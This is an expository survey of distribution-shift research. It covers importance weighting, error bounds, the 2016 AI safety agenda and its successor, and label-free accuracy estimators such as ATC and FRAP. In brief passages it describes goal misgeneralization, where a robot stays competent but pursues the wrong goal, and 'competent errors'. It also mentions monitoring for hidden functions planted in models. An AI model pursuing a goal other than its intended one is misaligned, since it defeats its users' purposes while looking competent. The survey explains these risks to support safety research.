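# Robustness to distribution shift, from the 2016 AI safety agenda to out-of-distribution research

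## What distribution shift is and how statisticians treated it before 2016

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning system was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a speech recogniser trained on quiet recordings may be used in cars and kitchens, or a model trained on one hospital's X-rays may be used at another hospital with different machines. Developers usually test these systems on a part of the original data that was set aside, so a good score is evidence of good performance only on more data of the same kind. Researchers call such data in-distribution and all other data out-of-distribution (OOD). They call a system robust to a shift if it keeps working despite the shift.

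Distribution shift is an older problem than modern AI. Survey statisticians have to draw conclusions about a whole population from a sample that does not resemble it, and economists had studied a closely related problem, sample selection bias, since the 1970s. In June 2016 a group of researchers put distribution shift on an agenda for AI safety. By then statisticians already had a method of correcting for it and a family of guarantees, and much of the later work addresses cases where these fail.

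### Covariate, label and concept shift

Here x is an input, such as a recording, and y is the correct output, such as the words spoken. The training distribution p₀ describes how often each pair of x and y occurs in the training data, and the deployment distribution p∗ describes how often each pair occurs when the system is in use. Engineers typically have plenty of labelled examples (inputs with their correct outputs) from p₀, but often have only inputs from p∗.

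No method can guarantee good performance on the test distribution without assuming some link between it and the training distribution. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which photographs of cats and dogs stay the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. No amount of the original training data or new, unlabeled photographs would reveal the change. Every method therefore assumes that something stays fixed, and the standard names for shifts indicate what that is.

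- **Covariate shift**: the inputs change in frequency, but the correct output for each input stays the same. In symbols, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.) A speech recogniser moves from offices to the street and hears more noise, but the right transcript of any given recording is what it always was.
- **Label shift**: the outputs change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each output look as they did before. Here p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. In January more of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as in June.
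- **Concept shift**: the correct output for a given input changes, so p(y|x) itself moves. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, use the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for. A language model trained before 2023 may well answer Paris Saint-Germain, when the right answer has become Inter Miami.

Label shift is fairly easy to correct. Suppose a classifier flags flu in 90% of the patients who have it and in 10% of those who do not, with both rates measured on the training data. In January it flags 34% of all patients. If s is the true share with flu, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.34, which gives s = 30% without any confirmed diagnoses from January. Correcting concept shift, by contrast, requires collecting new labels. Statisticians worked mostly on covariate shift.

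### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by w(x) = p∗(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of how common the input is in deployment to how common it is in training, so examples that resemble the deployment data count for more. The weighted average over the training data then equals, in expectation, an unweighted average over the deployment data, because multiplying by w(x) cancels p₀ and leaves p∗.

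Take a speech recogniser whose recordings fall into two groups, clean and noisy.

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training recordings (p₀) | 90% | 10% |
| Share of recordings in use (p∗) | 20% | 80% |
| Weight (p∗/p₀) | 0.22 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 60% |

On held-out training data, the system's accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. With the weights, the clean recordings contribute 0.9 × 0.22 × 95 = 19 points and the noisy ones 0.1 × 8 × 60 = 48, so the predicted accuracy in use is 67%. This prediction requires only the proportions of clean and noisy recordings in the new setting, not transcripts of them.

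The same weights can be used in training, where an error on a noisy recording would then count 36 times as much as an error on a clean one. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, with enough data, the density ratio is the best possible weight when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights move the errors to inputs that rarely occur in use. If the model can match the truth, equal weights are best, because the model can fit all inputs correctly without reweighting and uneven weights only add noise. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

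In practice the engineer doesn't know the ratio and has to estimate it. A common method is to pool equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and train a second classifier to tell which set each came from. In such a pool, 80 noisy recordings come from deployment for every 10 from training, so the odds that a noisy recording came from deployment are 8 to 1, which gives it a weight of 8.

Reweighting can fail without warning in two ways. First, the weights may miss differences that matter to the recogniser. If street noise is louder than the noise in the training recordings, the 60% no longer applies, and a simple split into clean and noisy will not show it. Second, covariate shift is an assumption about the correct outputs in deployment, which are unavailable. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural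 networks*, note that this assumption cannot be verified statistically.

### When the distributions barely overlap

Even with perfect weights, reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In the speech example, 100 noisy recordings out of 1,000 carry 80% of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on those 100. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of examples drawn directly from p∗ that would give an equally precise estimate. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the usual formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 6,444, so the effective sample size is about 155. The predicted 67% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 labelled recordings from actual use.

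The formula is a rule of thumb. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traced its derivation and found that it relies on a series of approximations. One result is that the answer depends only on the weights, not on the quantity being estimated. The formula works well enough for the speech example, where a fuller calculation gives about 141, but it is less accurate where the danger is greatest.

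If only 1% of the training recordings are noisy, the weight on each noisy recording rises to 80, and 1,000 recordings amount to about 16 effective examples. At 0.1%, they amount to fewer than two, and more than a third of all samples of 1,000 contain no noisy recordings. All the weights in such a sample are equal, so the formula gives a full 1,000 effective examples, and the normalised estimate of accuracy is about 95%, although the true accuracy is still 67%.

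Owen describes a similar collapse in a simulation of a software project. He wanted to estimate the chance that ten tasks, expected to take about 18 days in total, would take more than 70. To see more overruns, he made the seemingly sensible choice to sample from a version in which every task took four times as long on average. The 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one project carried 43% of the total weight.

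The method needs far more examples when inputs have many features. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of examples needed grows roughly as e raised to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over deployment data, of the logarithm of the weight. The divergences of independent features add up, so each feature that shifts multiplies the number of examples needed. If 100 independent features each shift mildly, with a divergence of 0.1, the total divergence is 10 and the method needs about 22,000 examples. With 300 such features, it needs about ten trillion. Images and recordings have far more than 300 dimensions, although these are not independent.

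If an input occurs in use but never in training, its weight is infinite and there is no training example to reweight. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate less variable but biases it. In the original example, capping the weight on noisy examples at 4 raises the effective sample size from 155 to about 219 but moves the predicted accuracy from 67% to an incorrect 72%.

### The distance bound

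The other classical approach gives up on predicting accuracy and asks how bad it could get. In its simplest form the guarantee reads

|accuracy on p₀ − accuracy on p∗| ≤ d(p₀, p∗),

where d is a distance between the two distributions. A common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the speech example that event is "the recording is noisy", with probability 10% in training and 80% in use, so d is 70 points. The bound therefore allows the accuracy in use to be anything from 21.5% to 100%. The actual drop is 24.5 points.

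The bound is loose because it doesn't take into account how much worse this recogniser does on noisy speech. The shift moves 70% of the recordings from clean to noisy, and the recogniser's error rate is 35 points higher on noisy ones, so its overall error rises by 24.5 points. But the bound must also hold for a recogniser that is perfect on clean speech and always wrong on noisy speech, whose error would rise by 70 points.

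Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, named two weaknesses of this kind of bound. Finite samples do not suffice to estimate the distance for arbitrary distributions, and the distance takes in every possible event, including ones on which no classifier under consideration could go wrong. Their replacement looks only at the places where two classifiers from the chosen family disagree with each other:

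error on p∗ ≤ error on p₀ + ½ d(HΔH) + λ.

Here H is the family of classifiers, and ½ d(HΔH) is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two of them can change from one distribution to the other. For sufficiently simple families, unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier in the family can achieve on the two distributions. If no classifier in the family does well on both, training on one cannot be expected to help with the other. Measuring λ requires labels from deployment, so users of the bound mostly assume it is small.

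The new distance can be as unhelpful as the old one. If the family contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the noisy recordings, the middle term is again 70 points, and the upper bound on the error is 78.5% plus λ, while the true error is 33%. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the bound is loose whenever a classifier can easily tell training data from deployment data. Classifiers can often do this with images or sound.

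Breitholtz and Johansson tested such guarantees on neural networks. They listed 25 published bounds and found that none had been computed in full in its original paper. They then computed four, two from the literature and two adaptations, on digit images and chest X-rays, in tasks designed so that covariate shift and overlap both held. All four allowed an error above 100%. Some became informative when part of the training data was used to choose a better starting point for the analysis. The tightest bound that could be computed from the available data used importance weights, so it still required overlap.

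Tighter bounds are possible with a further assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for a second classifier that agrees with the model on training data but disagrees with it as often as possible on the new inputs. If the true labels disagree with the model no more than this classifier does, its disagreement gives an upper bound on the model's error. The bound held in nearly all of their tests on image data. However, according to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the estimated bound can fall below the true error if the search misses the classifier that disagrees most.

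A bound of this type is also of little help in comparing models. It limits accuracy in use to a band around accuracy on the training distribution, and a wide band allows any pattern inside it. Yet *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that on many shifts, when the two accuracies are plotted against each other, real models fall close to a single line, well away from the line where the two are equal.

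### What later work asked, and two ways to fail

Weighting and bounds both address whether the system still performs well on average in its new setting. Someone who relies on the transcripts also needs to know whether the system can detect its own failures. A recogniser that gets 67% of recordings right and flags nearly all of its errors may be safer than one that gets 80% right and flags none. A third problem is what the system should do when it detects a failure. A dictation program can prompt the speaker to repeat the sentence, but a car on a motorway cannot stop and wait for an answer. Progress on one of these problems need not bring progress on the others, and research after 2016 mostly pursued them separately.

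A system can also fail in more than one way under distribution shift. For example, a delivery robot might learn its job in a building where the mailroom is next to the lift, then move to a building with glass doors, which it never met in training. If it drives into the glass and drops the parcels, that is a capability failure, meaning the system no longer acts competently on new data.

Suppose the same robot works in a building with ordinary doors, where the mailroom is at the far end of the corridor. It steers around people, opens every door, and stacks the parcels neatly beside the lift, so it delivers none of them, just as in the other building. In training, going to the mailroom had always meant going to the lift, so the robot never had to distinguish the two goals. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system stays competent on new data but pursues a goal other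 than the intended one.

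## What the 2016 safety agenda asked for, and who took it up

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June 2016, included distribution shift as one of five items on a research agenda about accidents in machine learning. It defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The six authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems that researchers could study with existing systems, whereas public debate about AI accidents had focused on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals.

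### A fault of learning, not of the objective

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted its problems by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning from unlimited data would lead to harm. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Sometimes the designer can recognise the right behaviour but can't check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to answer questions about every object.

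In the remaining cases, the objective is right and a system with accurate beliefs would behave well, but the system learned from too little data or badly chosen data, or its model is too simple. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" puts distribution shift in this group, along with the problem of exploring safely, such as trying new ways to mop without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.

On this view, distribution shift causes harm by leading the system to false beliefs. The delivery robot that stacks its parcels beside the lift doesn't fit this account well. Its training was too uniform, but more accurate beliefs about the building would not make it go to the mailroom.

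### Confident mistakes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* opens its section on distribution shift with people doing something unfamiliar, such as flying an aeroplane, visiting a very different country or looking after children for the first time. They will make mistakes, but they can recognise their own ignorance, which the paper calls a key and often rare skill. Machine learning systems mostly lacked this skill. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong transcripts, as some of the paper's authors had seen in their own work.

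Their other examples follow the same pattern. A cleaning robot that found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors may use them in an office. If the office has pets and the robot has never encountered one, it might try to wash them with soap. A diagnostic system may be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody passes the case to a doctor. An agent in charge of a power grid may wrongly conclude that a region urgently needs more electricity, and overload the grid. In the last two cases the confidence matters as much as the error, because it means nobody is prompted to step in.

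Safety checks can fail in the same way. An engineer might program a vehicle to proceed only if its vision system classifies the route as clear. But that classification also comes from a trained model, and it may be wrong without warning on sufficiently unfamiliar data.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set two goals. A model should often perform well on the deployment distribution, and it should be able to tell when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

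### Three families of methods, and their weaknesses

Researchers had already written a great deal about distribution shift, so much of the section reviews existing methods. One family of methods either assumes covariate shift and uses importance weighting, or assumes a well-specified model, meaning one that can match the true distribution. Amodei and colleagues noted the known problem that importance weights can be unstable. For safety, they worried more that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

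If the model family contains the truth, engineers don't need weights, and the only obstacle is limited data. In practice, the family often doesn't contain the truth. A very flexible family, such as large neural networks, makes this less likely, but even the set of all possible computer programs would not eliminate the problem, because a finite dataset only allows learning among programs up to a certain length, and the process that produces the data may need a longer one.

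Another option is to model how the data arise and assume that something else stays fixed, as in label shift. Such assumptions are easier to test because they involve more than the missing labels. But these methods degrade even more when the model is wrong.

Partially specified models make assumptions about some aspects of the data and few or none about the rest, because a complete model is likely to be wrong somewhere. For example, suppose that y is a linear function of x plus noise, and that the noise averages zero at every x. We can then recover the line without knowing anything else about the noise, and the line remains the best predictor by squared error however the inputs shift. Econometricians had built a large set of tools on this idea.

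For safety, the most striking use of partially specified models is unsupervised risk estimation, estimating a model's error on new data without any correct labels. The method models only the errors, so it might work even when the new data look nothing like the old and accurate prediction is impossible, because it then only has to report that the error is large. This would meet the agenda's goal of recognizing when a model performs badly, but not its goal of performing well on new data. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" named two weaknesses of the approach. Machine learning researchers had done little to develop partially specified models, and such models might work only in simple situations or give only very cautious predictions.

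In the last family of approaches, developers train one model on many distributions, hoping that if it copes with all of them it will also cope with a new one. One author had found that this worked in speech recognition. It is an engineering approach with no guarantee of success, so developers would have to test the model on data very different from every training set. They would probably also still need a way to recognise inputs too novel for the model to predict well.

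### What to do after detection

Amodei and colleagues saw two difficulties with asking a person for help, the obvious response to a detected failure. When the output is complex, such as a whole sentence, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask. For emergencies they looked to control theory, which offers ways to switch to cautious behavior. As far as they knew, nobody had yet combined these with methods for detecting that a model is facing inputs it can't handle.

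A system that can act has more options than a classifier. A robot in a noisy room can move closer to the speaker. Other systems can try a risky chemical reaction under controlled conditions first, or seek practice with accented speech before they have to rely on that skill. The authors found little work of this kind in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They suspected that the popular test environments were too simple to require it.

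"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also borrowed an idea from software engineering, where a component comes with a contract guaranteeing that its output will have certain properties if its inputs meet certain conditions. Most machine learning systems have a very weak implicit contract, which guarantees good performance only if the training and deployment distributions are identical, a condition that is rare and hard to check. The paper called for contracts with less demanding conditions. The linear model above has one, since it allows any change in the inputs as long as their relation to y holds and the noise still averages zero. A different kind of contract lets a robot pursue its task as well as it can, provided that a known cautious policy could always bring it back to a safe region.

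The proposed experiment was more modest. Researchers would train a state-of-the-art speech system on a standard dataset and then test it on other data, such as noisy and accented speech. The system had to be well calibrated on this data, even if its results were poor. If it claimed 60% confidence in a set of transcripts, about 60% of them should be correct. It also had to perform as well as before on the original data. A more ambitious hope was for a single method that could estimate, or at least bound, a model's performance on new distributions across speech, text and images.

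### Who cited the agenda

Research on unfamiliar inputs, calibration and robustness grew quickly after 2016, but the timing alone does not show that the agenda caused it. Citations in five well-known later papers give mixed evidence on whether it did.

The clearest link came within months, when Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) cited the agenda twice in the opening paragraph of *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. One citation supports the observation that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence. The other supports the statement that estimating when a model is in error is of great concern to AI safety. Their experiments also come close to the one Amodei and colleagues proposed. They mixed recorded speech with noise from streets, restaurants and trains, and added a set of Chinese recordings. But they tested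 whether a recogniser's confidence could separate unfamiliar from familiar speech, not whether that confidence was calibrated.

Three years later, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted data. It cited the agenda once, to motivate the study with the claim that robustness to shift is necessary for safe deployment. The study would have looked much the same without that citation. Its tools came from other work, including the baseline by Hendrycks and Gimpel, so some of the agenda's influence may have been indirect.

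The main benchmark papers show less of a link to the agenda. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested image classifiers on blur, snow, fog and other distortions, and did not cite the agenda. Neither did Miller and colleagues, who found that models' accuracy on shifted data is often linearly related to their accuracy on data from the original distribution. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as tumour images from different hospitals. They did not cite the agenda in their introduction or main review of earlier benchmarks.

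Both papers that cite the agenda concern a model's ability to signal its own failures. The other three mainly measure how well models perform. These are the two parts of the 2016 goal, and the split suggests that the agenda mattered more for research on signaling failures, though five papers are a small sample.

None of the five shares an author with the agenda, but some of the researchers had worked together. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, also wrote a 2016 paper on unsupervised risk estimation with Percy Liang and a 2017 paper on poisoned training data with Liang and Pang Wei Koh. Liang and Koh then worked on both WILDS and the study by Miller and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, funded Paul Christiano's work on the agenda and later the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich. Researchers who did not cite the agenda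 may therefore still have known of it, but these links do not show that it shaped their work.

*A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018), a retrospective published by the same institute, credits papers like this one with helping AI researchers agree on core issues. Praise on a safety organisation's website is weak evidence about the mainstream, but the summary is more informative about which ideas lasted. For distribution shift, it describes only two directions, recognising new situations and safely transferring knowledge from familiar ones, and omits the earlier paper's partially specified models and contracts.

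### The older roots

The benchmark papers cite earlier work, most of it independent of AI safety. Speech researchers had long tested their systems on street noise and background chatter, and Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a standard collection of noisy speech from 2000. Hendrycks and Gimpel had taken their noises from the same collection. Detection research also has a long history, and Ovadia and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop on recognising novel inputs to neural networks.

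WILDS grew largely out of domain adaptation, the study of how to make a model trained in one setting work in another. Koh and colleagues list earlier datasets for product reviews (2007) and object recognition (2010), among others. They also worked with specialists in fields such as medicine and wildlife monitoring, who often had to deal with shift in their own work.

Miller and colleagues started from domain adaptation theory and a problem of dataset bias, the effect of how researchers happened to collect their data. Benjamin Recht and others had built new test sets for popular image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The small differences that remained changed the models' accuracy substantially.

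The agenda drew on this literature. It and the WILDS paper both cite the 2007 work on product reviews, so a resemblance between the agenda and a later benchmark may just come from a common source.

The study of adversarial examples, one of the largest branches of robustness research, lay outside the agenda's five problems. Adversarial examples are inputs with small distortions crafted to fool a classifier, and researchers had described them in image networks by 2014. Amodei and colleagues mentioned attacks on machine learning only under security, as a related topic. By 2019, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich, the subject had become so popular that many researchers used "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness.

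Most of the work on benchmarks would probably have happened without the agenda. Its clearest contribution was to give researchers a safety reason for studying whether models can detect their own errors.

### The agenda revised in 2021

Five years later two of the original authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, helped write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). Hendrycks and colleagues described it as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems, which they grouped under robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. External safety covers the surroundings in which people use AI, such as computer security.

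This arrangement splits the old section on shift between robustness, which covers performing well on unfamiliar data, and monitoring, which covers recognising failure. Robustness now also includes adversarial attacks, and monitoring also includes the search for hidden functions that an attacker has planted in a model and for abilities that its developers did not expect.

In 2016 the main example of distribution shift was a move from one setting to another, such as from clean to noisy speech, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues were more concerned with rare events within a single setting. A driving system has to recognise stop signs that are tilted or partly hidden, but it should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Even very large driving datasets had not solved this. They also pointed to the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual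 market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They recommended harsher tests, more unusual training data and models that adapt after deployment, but did not mention the econometric methods from the 2016 agenda.

For monitoring, they took as their model high-reliability organisations such as the operators of nuclear power plants and air traffic control. A detector there has to catch most hazards and raise few false alarms, because people stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. The existing tools were poor by this standard. Detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as abnormal if they had not seen that kind of noise before. The researchers also considered calibration harder on unfamiliar data than on ordinary test data.

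The 2021 paper also covers a failure that the original taxonomy had handled badly. Under robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that researchers study "competent errors", in which an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to pay for a flight with a credit card but books the wrong destination. Under alignment, they warned that a system in operation may pursue a different objective from the one written into it. They connected the two ideas in their conclusion, writing that a rare event could lead a system to pursue the wrong goal even if its designers had found the right objective.

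## Estimating a model's error without labels

The 2016 agenda's example of a partially specified model was a line, y = wx + v, where the only assumption is that the noise v averages zero at every x. This is enough to find w, because x times the noise then also averages zero, so E[x(y − wx)] = 0, where E means the average over the data. Rearranging gives w = E[xy] / E[x²], and a labelled sample provides both averages.

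Statisticians call averages such as E[xy] moments, and the method of moments finds unknown quantities by solving equations that relate these moments. Econometricians have used it since the late 1940s to estimate economic relationships without a full model of the data. The regression still needs labels because E[xy] includes y. Estimating a model's error on new data without labels requires moments that don't include y, which can be computed from several predictors of the same y.

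### Learning accuracy from agreement

Suppose three programs answer the same yes/no questions, and the right answer is yes for half of them. Each program is wrong equally often when the right answer is yes and when it is no. Their errors are independent, so for a given right answer, a mistake by one program doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. The programs are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, but an observer sees only their answers.

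If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, a program's correlation with the right answer is twice its accuracy minus one, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Because the programs' errors are independent, the correlation between any two programs is the product of their correlations with the right answer. This gives 0.48 for the first and second, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. The observer can measure all three without labels by subtracting the share of questions on which two programs disagree from the share on which they agree. The first two programs agree on 74% of the questions and disagree on 26%, which gives 0.48.

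The accuracies follow from these correlations. For the first program, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and the square root is 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the three correlations equally well, so the formula recovers accuracies only "up to sign", as Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) put it in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*. More data would not help, because reversing every entry in the answer key does not change the programs' answers. Users of the method therefore assume that the programs are better than chance.

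The independence assumption can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose the second and third programs are both wrong on 15% of the questions, rather than the 6% that independence implies. They then agree on 80% of the questions, so their correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.60.

| | First program | Second program | Third program |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Estimate if errors are independent | 90% (or 10%) | 80% (or 20%) | 70% (or 30%) |
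| Estimate if the second and third share errors | 75% (or 25%) | 97% (or 3%) | 82% (or 18%) |

The best program now looks like the worst. The false accuracies also fit the observed answers perfectly, so the observer could not detect the error from the unlabelled data.

More predictors allow a partial remedy for shared errors. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues calculate each predictor's accuracy from every pair of the others and take the median, which works if most pairs are free of shared errors. They tested this on a real task in which several rough rules label a dataset. The labels had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 64.8 out of 100 without the correction and 68.1 with it. The same amount of labelled data gave 71.8.

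### From three predictors to three views

In June 2016, the same month as the agenda, Steinhardt and Liang's *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* extended this reasoning from votes to a model's full predictions. Risk here is the average loss on the new distribution. Methods going back to Dawid and Skene in 1979 mostly estimated how often classifiers are wrong. Steinhardt and Liang could also estimate the log loss, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it.

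The method uses three views instead of three programs, where views are parts of one input that are independent given the label. A patient's blood test, scan and questionnaire would qualify if, among patients with the same disease, the results of one didn't help predict the others. The model scores every class from each view and adds up the three scores. Its loss is a term A that depends only on the input, minus the total score of the correct class. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the average of A. The average score of the correct class depends on unknown quantities, which are the share π(j) of inputs that belong to class j and the average score M₁(i, j) that the first view gives to class i when the true class is j, with M₂ and M₃ defined likewise for the other two views.

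The method finds them as follows.

1. Run the model on the unlabelled inputs and average the scores in each view, the products of scores from two views, and the products of scores from all three.
2. Write down the moment equations. Within a class the views are independent, so the average of a product equals the product of the averages. For any classes a, b and c, the three-way equation is E[f₁(a) f₂(b) f₃(c)] = Σⱼ π(j) M₁(a, j) M₂(b, j) M₃(c, j), where f₁(a) is the first view's score for class a. The left side is a measured average, and the right side contains only the unknowns.
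3. Solve the equations. With k classes, the three-way averages fill a cube of k × k × k numbers. Tensor decomposition splits the cube into k simple pieces, one for each class.
4. Match the pieces to the classes, since they come without names. A standard matching algorithm finds the assignment with the lowest total loss, without trying every possible order.
5. Calculate the risk as E[A] − Σⱼ π(j) [M₁(j, j) + M₂(j, j) + M₃(j, j)].

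Their Theorem 1 guarantees that, with enough unlabelled examples, the estimates of π and M are very likely to come within any chosen margin of the truth, up to a relabelling of the classes. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The number needed also grows with the number of classes (roughly as its cube, in practice), the variability of the scores and the rarity of the rarest class, but does not depend on how many parameters the model has. It becomes infinite if the views carry no information about the label. The theorem does not require the new data to resemble the training data, and the model can be wrong. Steinhardt and Liang presented this as an example of a contract for machine learning, under which the estimated error is close to the real one if the views are independent.

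The fourth step has the same ambiguity as the square root. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model that learns to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, and then meets data in which the two definitions have been swapped. The images look the same as before, so no method could detect the swap without labels. Choosing the assignment with the lowest loss therefore gives what they call the "optimistic risk", which equals the true risk only if the model's scores still favour the right classes on average. If a model sorts its inputs perfectly but by the wrong definition, its estimated error will be very low, which is a concern for systems that competently pursue a wrong goal.

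Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, so the three views were independent by construction. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images and then dimmed the test images in a pattern that depended on distance from the centre. The method estimated the model's risk accurately at every strength of distortion, using 10,000 unlabelled test images.

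They also used the estimated risk to retrain the model without new labels. Under mild distortion the retrained model did worse than the original, but under strong distortion it came close to a model trained with labels on the distorted images. Starting from a model trained on only 300 labelled images generally also worked, but less reliably.

This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show how often real data come in independent views. The pixels of an ordinary photograph aren't independent views, and even with digits, people write a 4 in more than one way, so the style of one part of the image predicts the style of another. Steinhardt and Liang could allow for such styles by treating each as a separate class, provided the model's scores differed between them. They called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework, and left open whether the risk can still be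 estimated when the views are partly dependent.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most later estimators for large image classifiers use the model's own outputs and need no separate views. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of held-out training data. ATC finds the confidence level that 8% of those examples, matching the error rate, fall below. If 25% of the new inputs fall below the same level, the estimated error is 25%. The estimate can still be accurate when the classifier is overconfident throughout, because it depends only on how examples rank by confidence and where the threshold falls.

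Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with true accuracy on many image and text datasets. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, estimates from the better variant of ATC were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, and those from the best alternative by 5.8. When the new data contained unfamiliar members of familiar categories, such as dog breeds the model had not seen in training, the same variant's estimates were off by 7 to 18 points, though they were still more accurate than the alternatives.

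No estimator can avoid such failures altogether. Garg and colleagues proved that knowing the entire training distribution and exactly how common every input is in the new data is not enough to work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. The assumptions about the shift must also determine p(y|x) for the new data, because if two versions remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other.

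The same unlabelled data can be consistent with either a rise or a fall in a model's accuracy. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu and 30% of the others have a fever. A program that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever is right 80% of the time. Next month, 78% of patients have a fever. If this is label shift, flu has become more common, but fever is as common as before among patients with flu and among those without it. In that case, 80% of patients have flu and the program's accuracy has risen to 86%. If it is covariate shift, patients with a fever are as likely to have flu as before, as are patients without one, and the accuracy has fallen to about 78%.

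Unsupervised risk estimation was appealing in 2016 because it might work even where accurate prediction was impossible. The proof limits this hope by showing that, without assumptions about the particular model or the shift, finding the model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Steinhardt and Liang's theorem is consistent with the proof because it assumes independence, which is a strong assumption about the new data.

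ATC also assumes that the share of inputs above the threshold keeps matching the share of correct answers. Garg and colleagues found a simple setting where this holds. Their classifier used one reliable feature and one spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. ATC's estimates stayed accurate however much the spurious feature's link to the label changed. But if the reliable feature covered a narrower range in the new data, ATC could overestimate the classifier's accuracy. ATC also counts every confident mistake as a correct answer, and confident mistakes were the main concern in the 2016 agenda.

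Most newer estimators try to improve the signal used to estimate error. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) use the classifier's raw scores, because converting them to probabilities discards information. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust the confidence separately for each class, which helps when some classes are rare. Another method, agreement-on-the-line, estimates error from how often different models agree.

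*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a more substantial change by adding a second model with broader training, CLIP, which was trained on a wide range of images and their captions. Its method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's outputs so that CLIP's confidence is comparable to the classifier's. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the average. Finally, it applies a threshold as ATC does.

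Across 18 test settings, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for ATC, but the gain varied by dataset. On newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, FRAP was off by 2 points and ATC by 12 or more. On shifted digit images, FRAP was off by 12 points, while averaging the classifier's confidence was off by 2.

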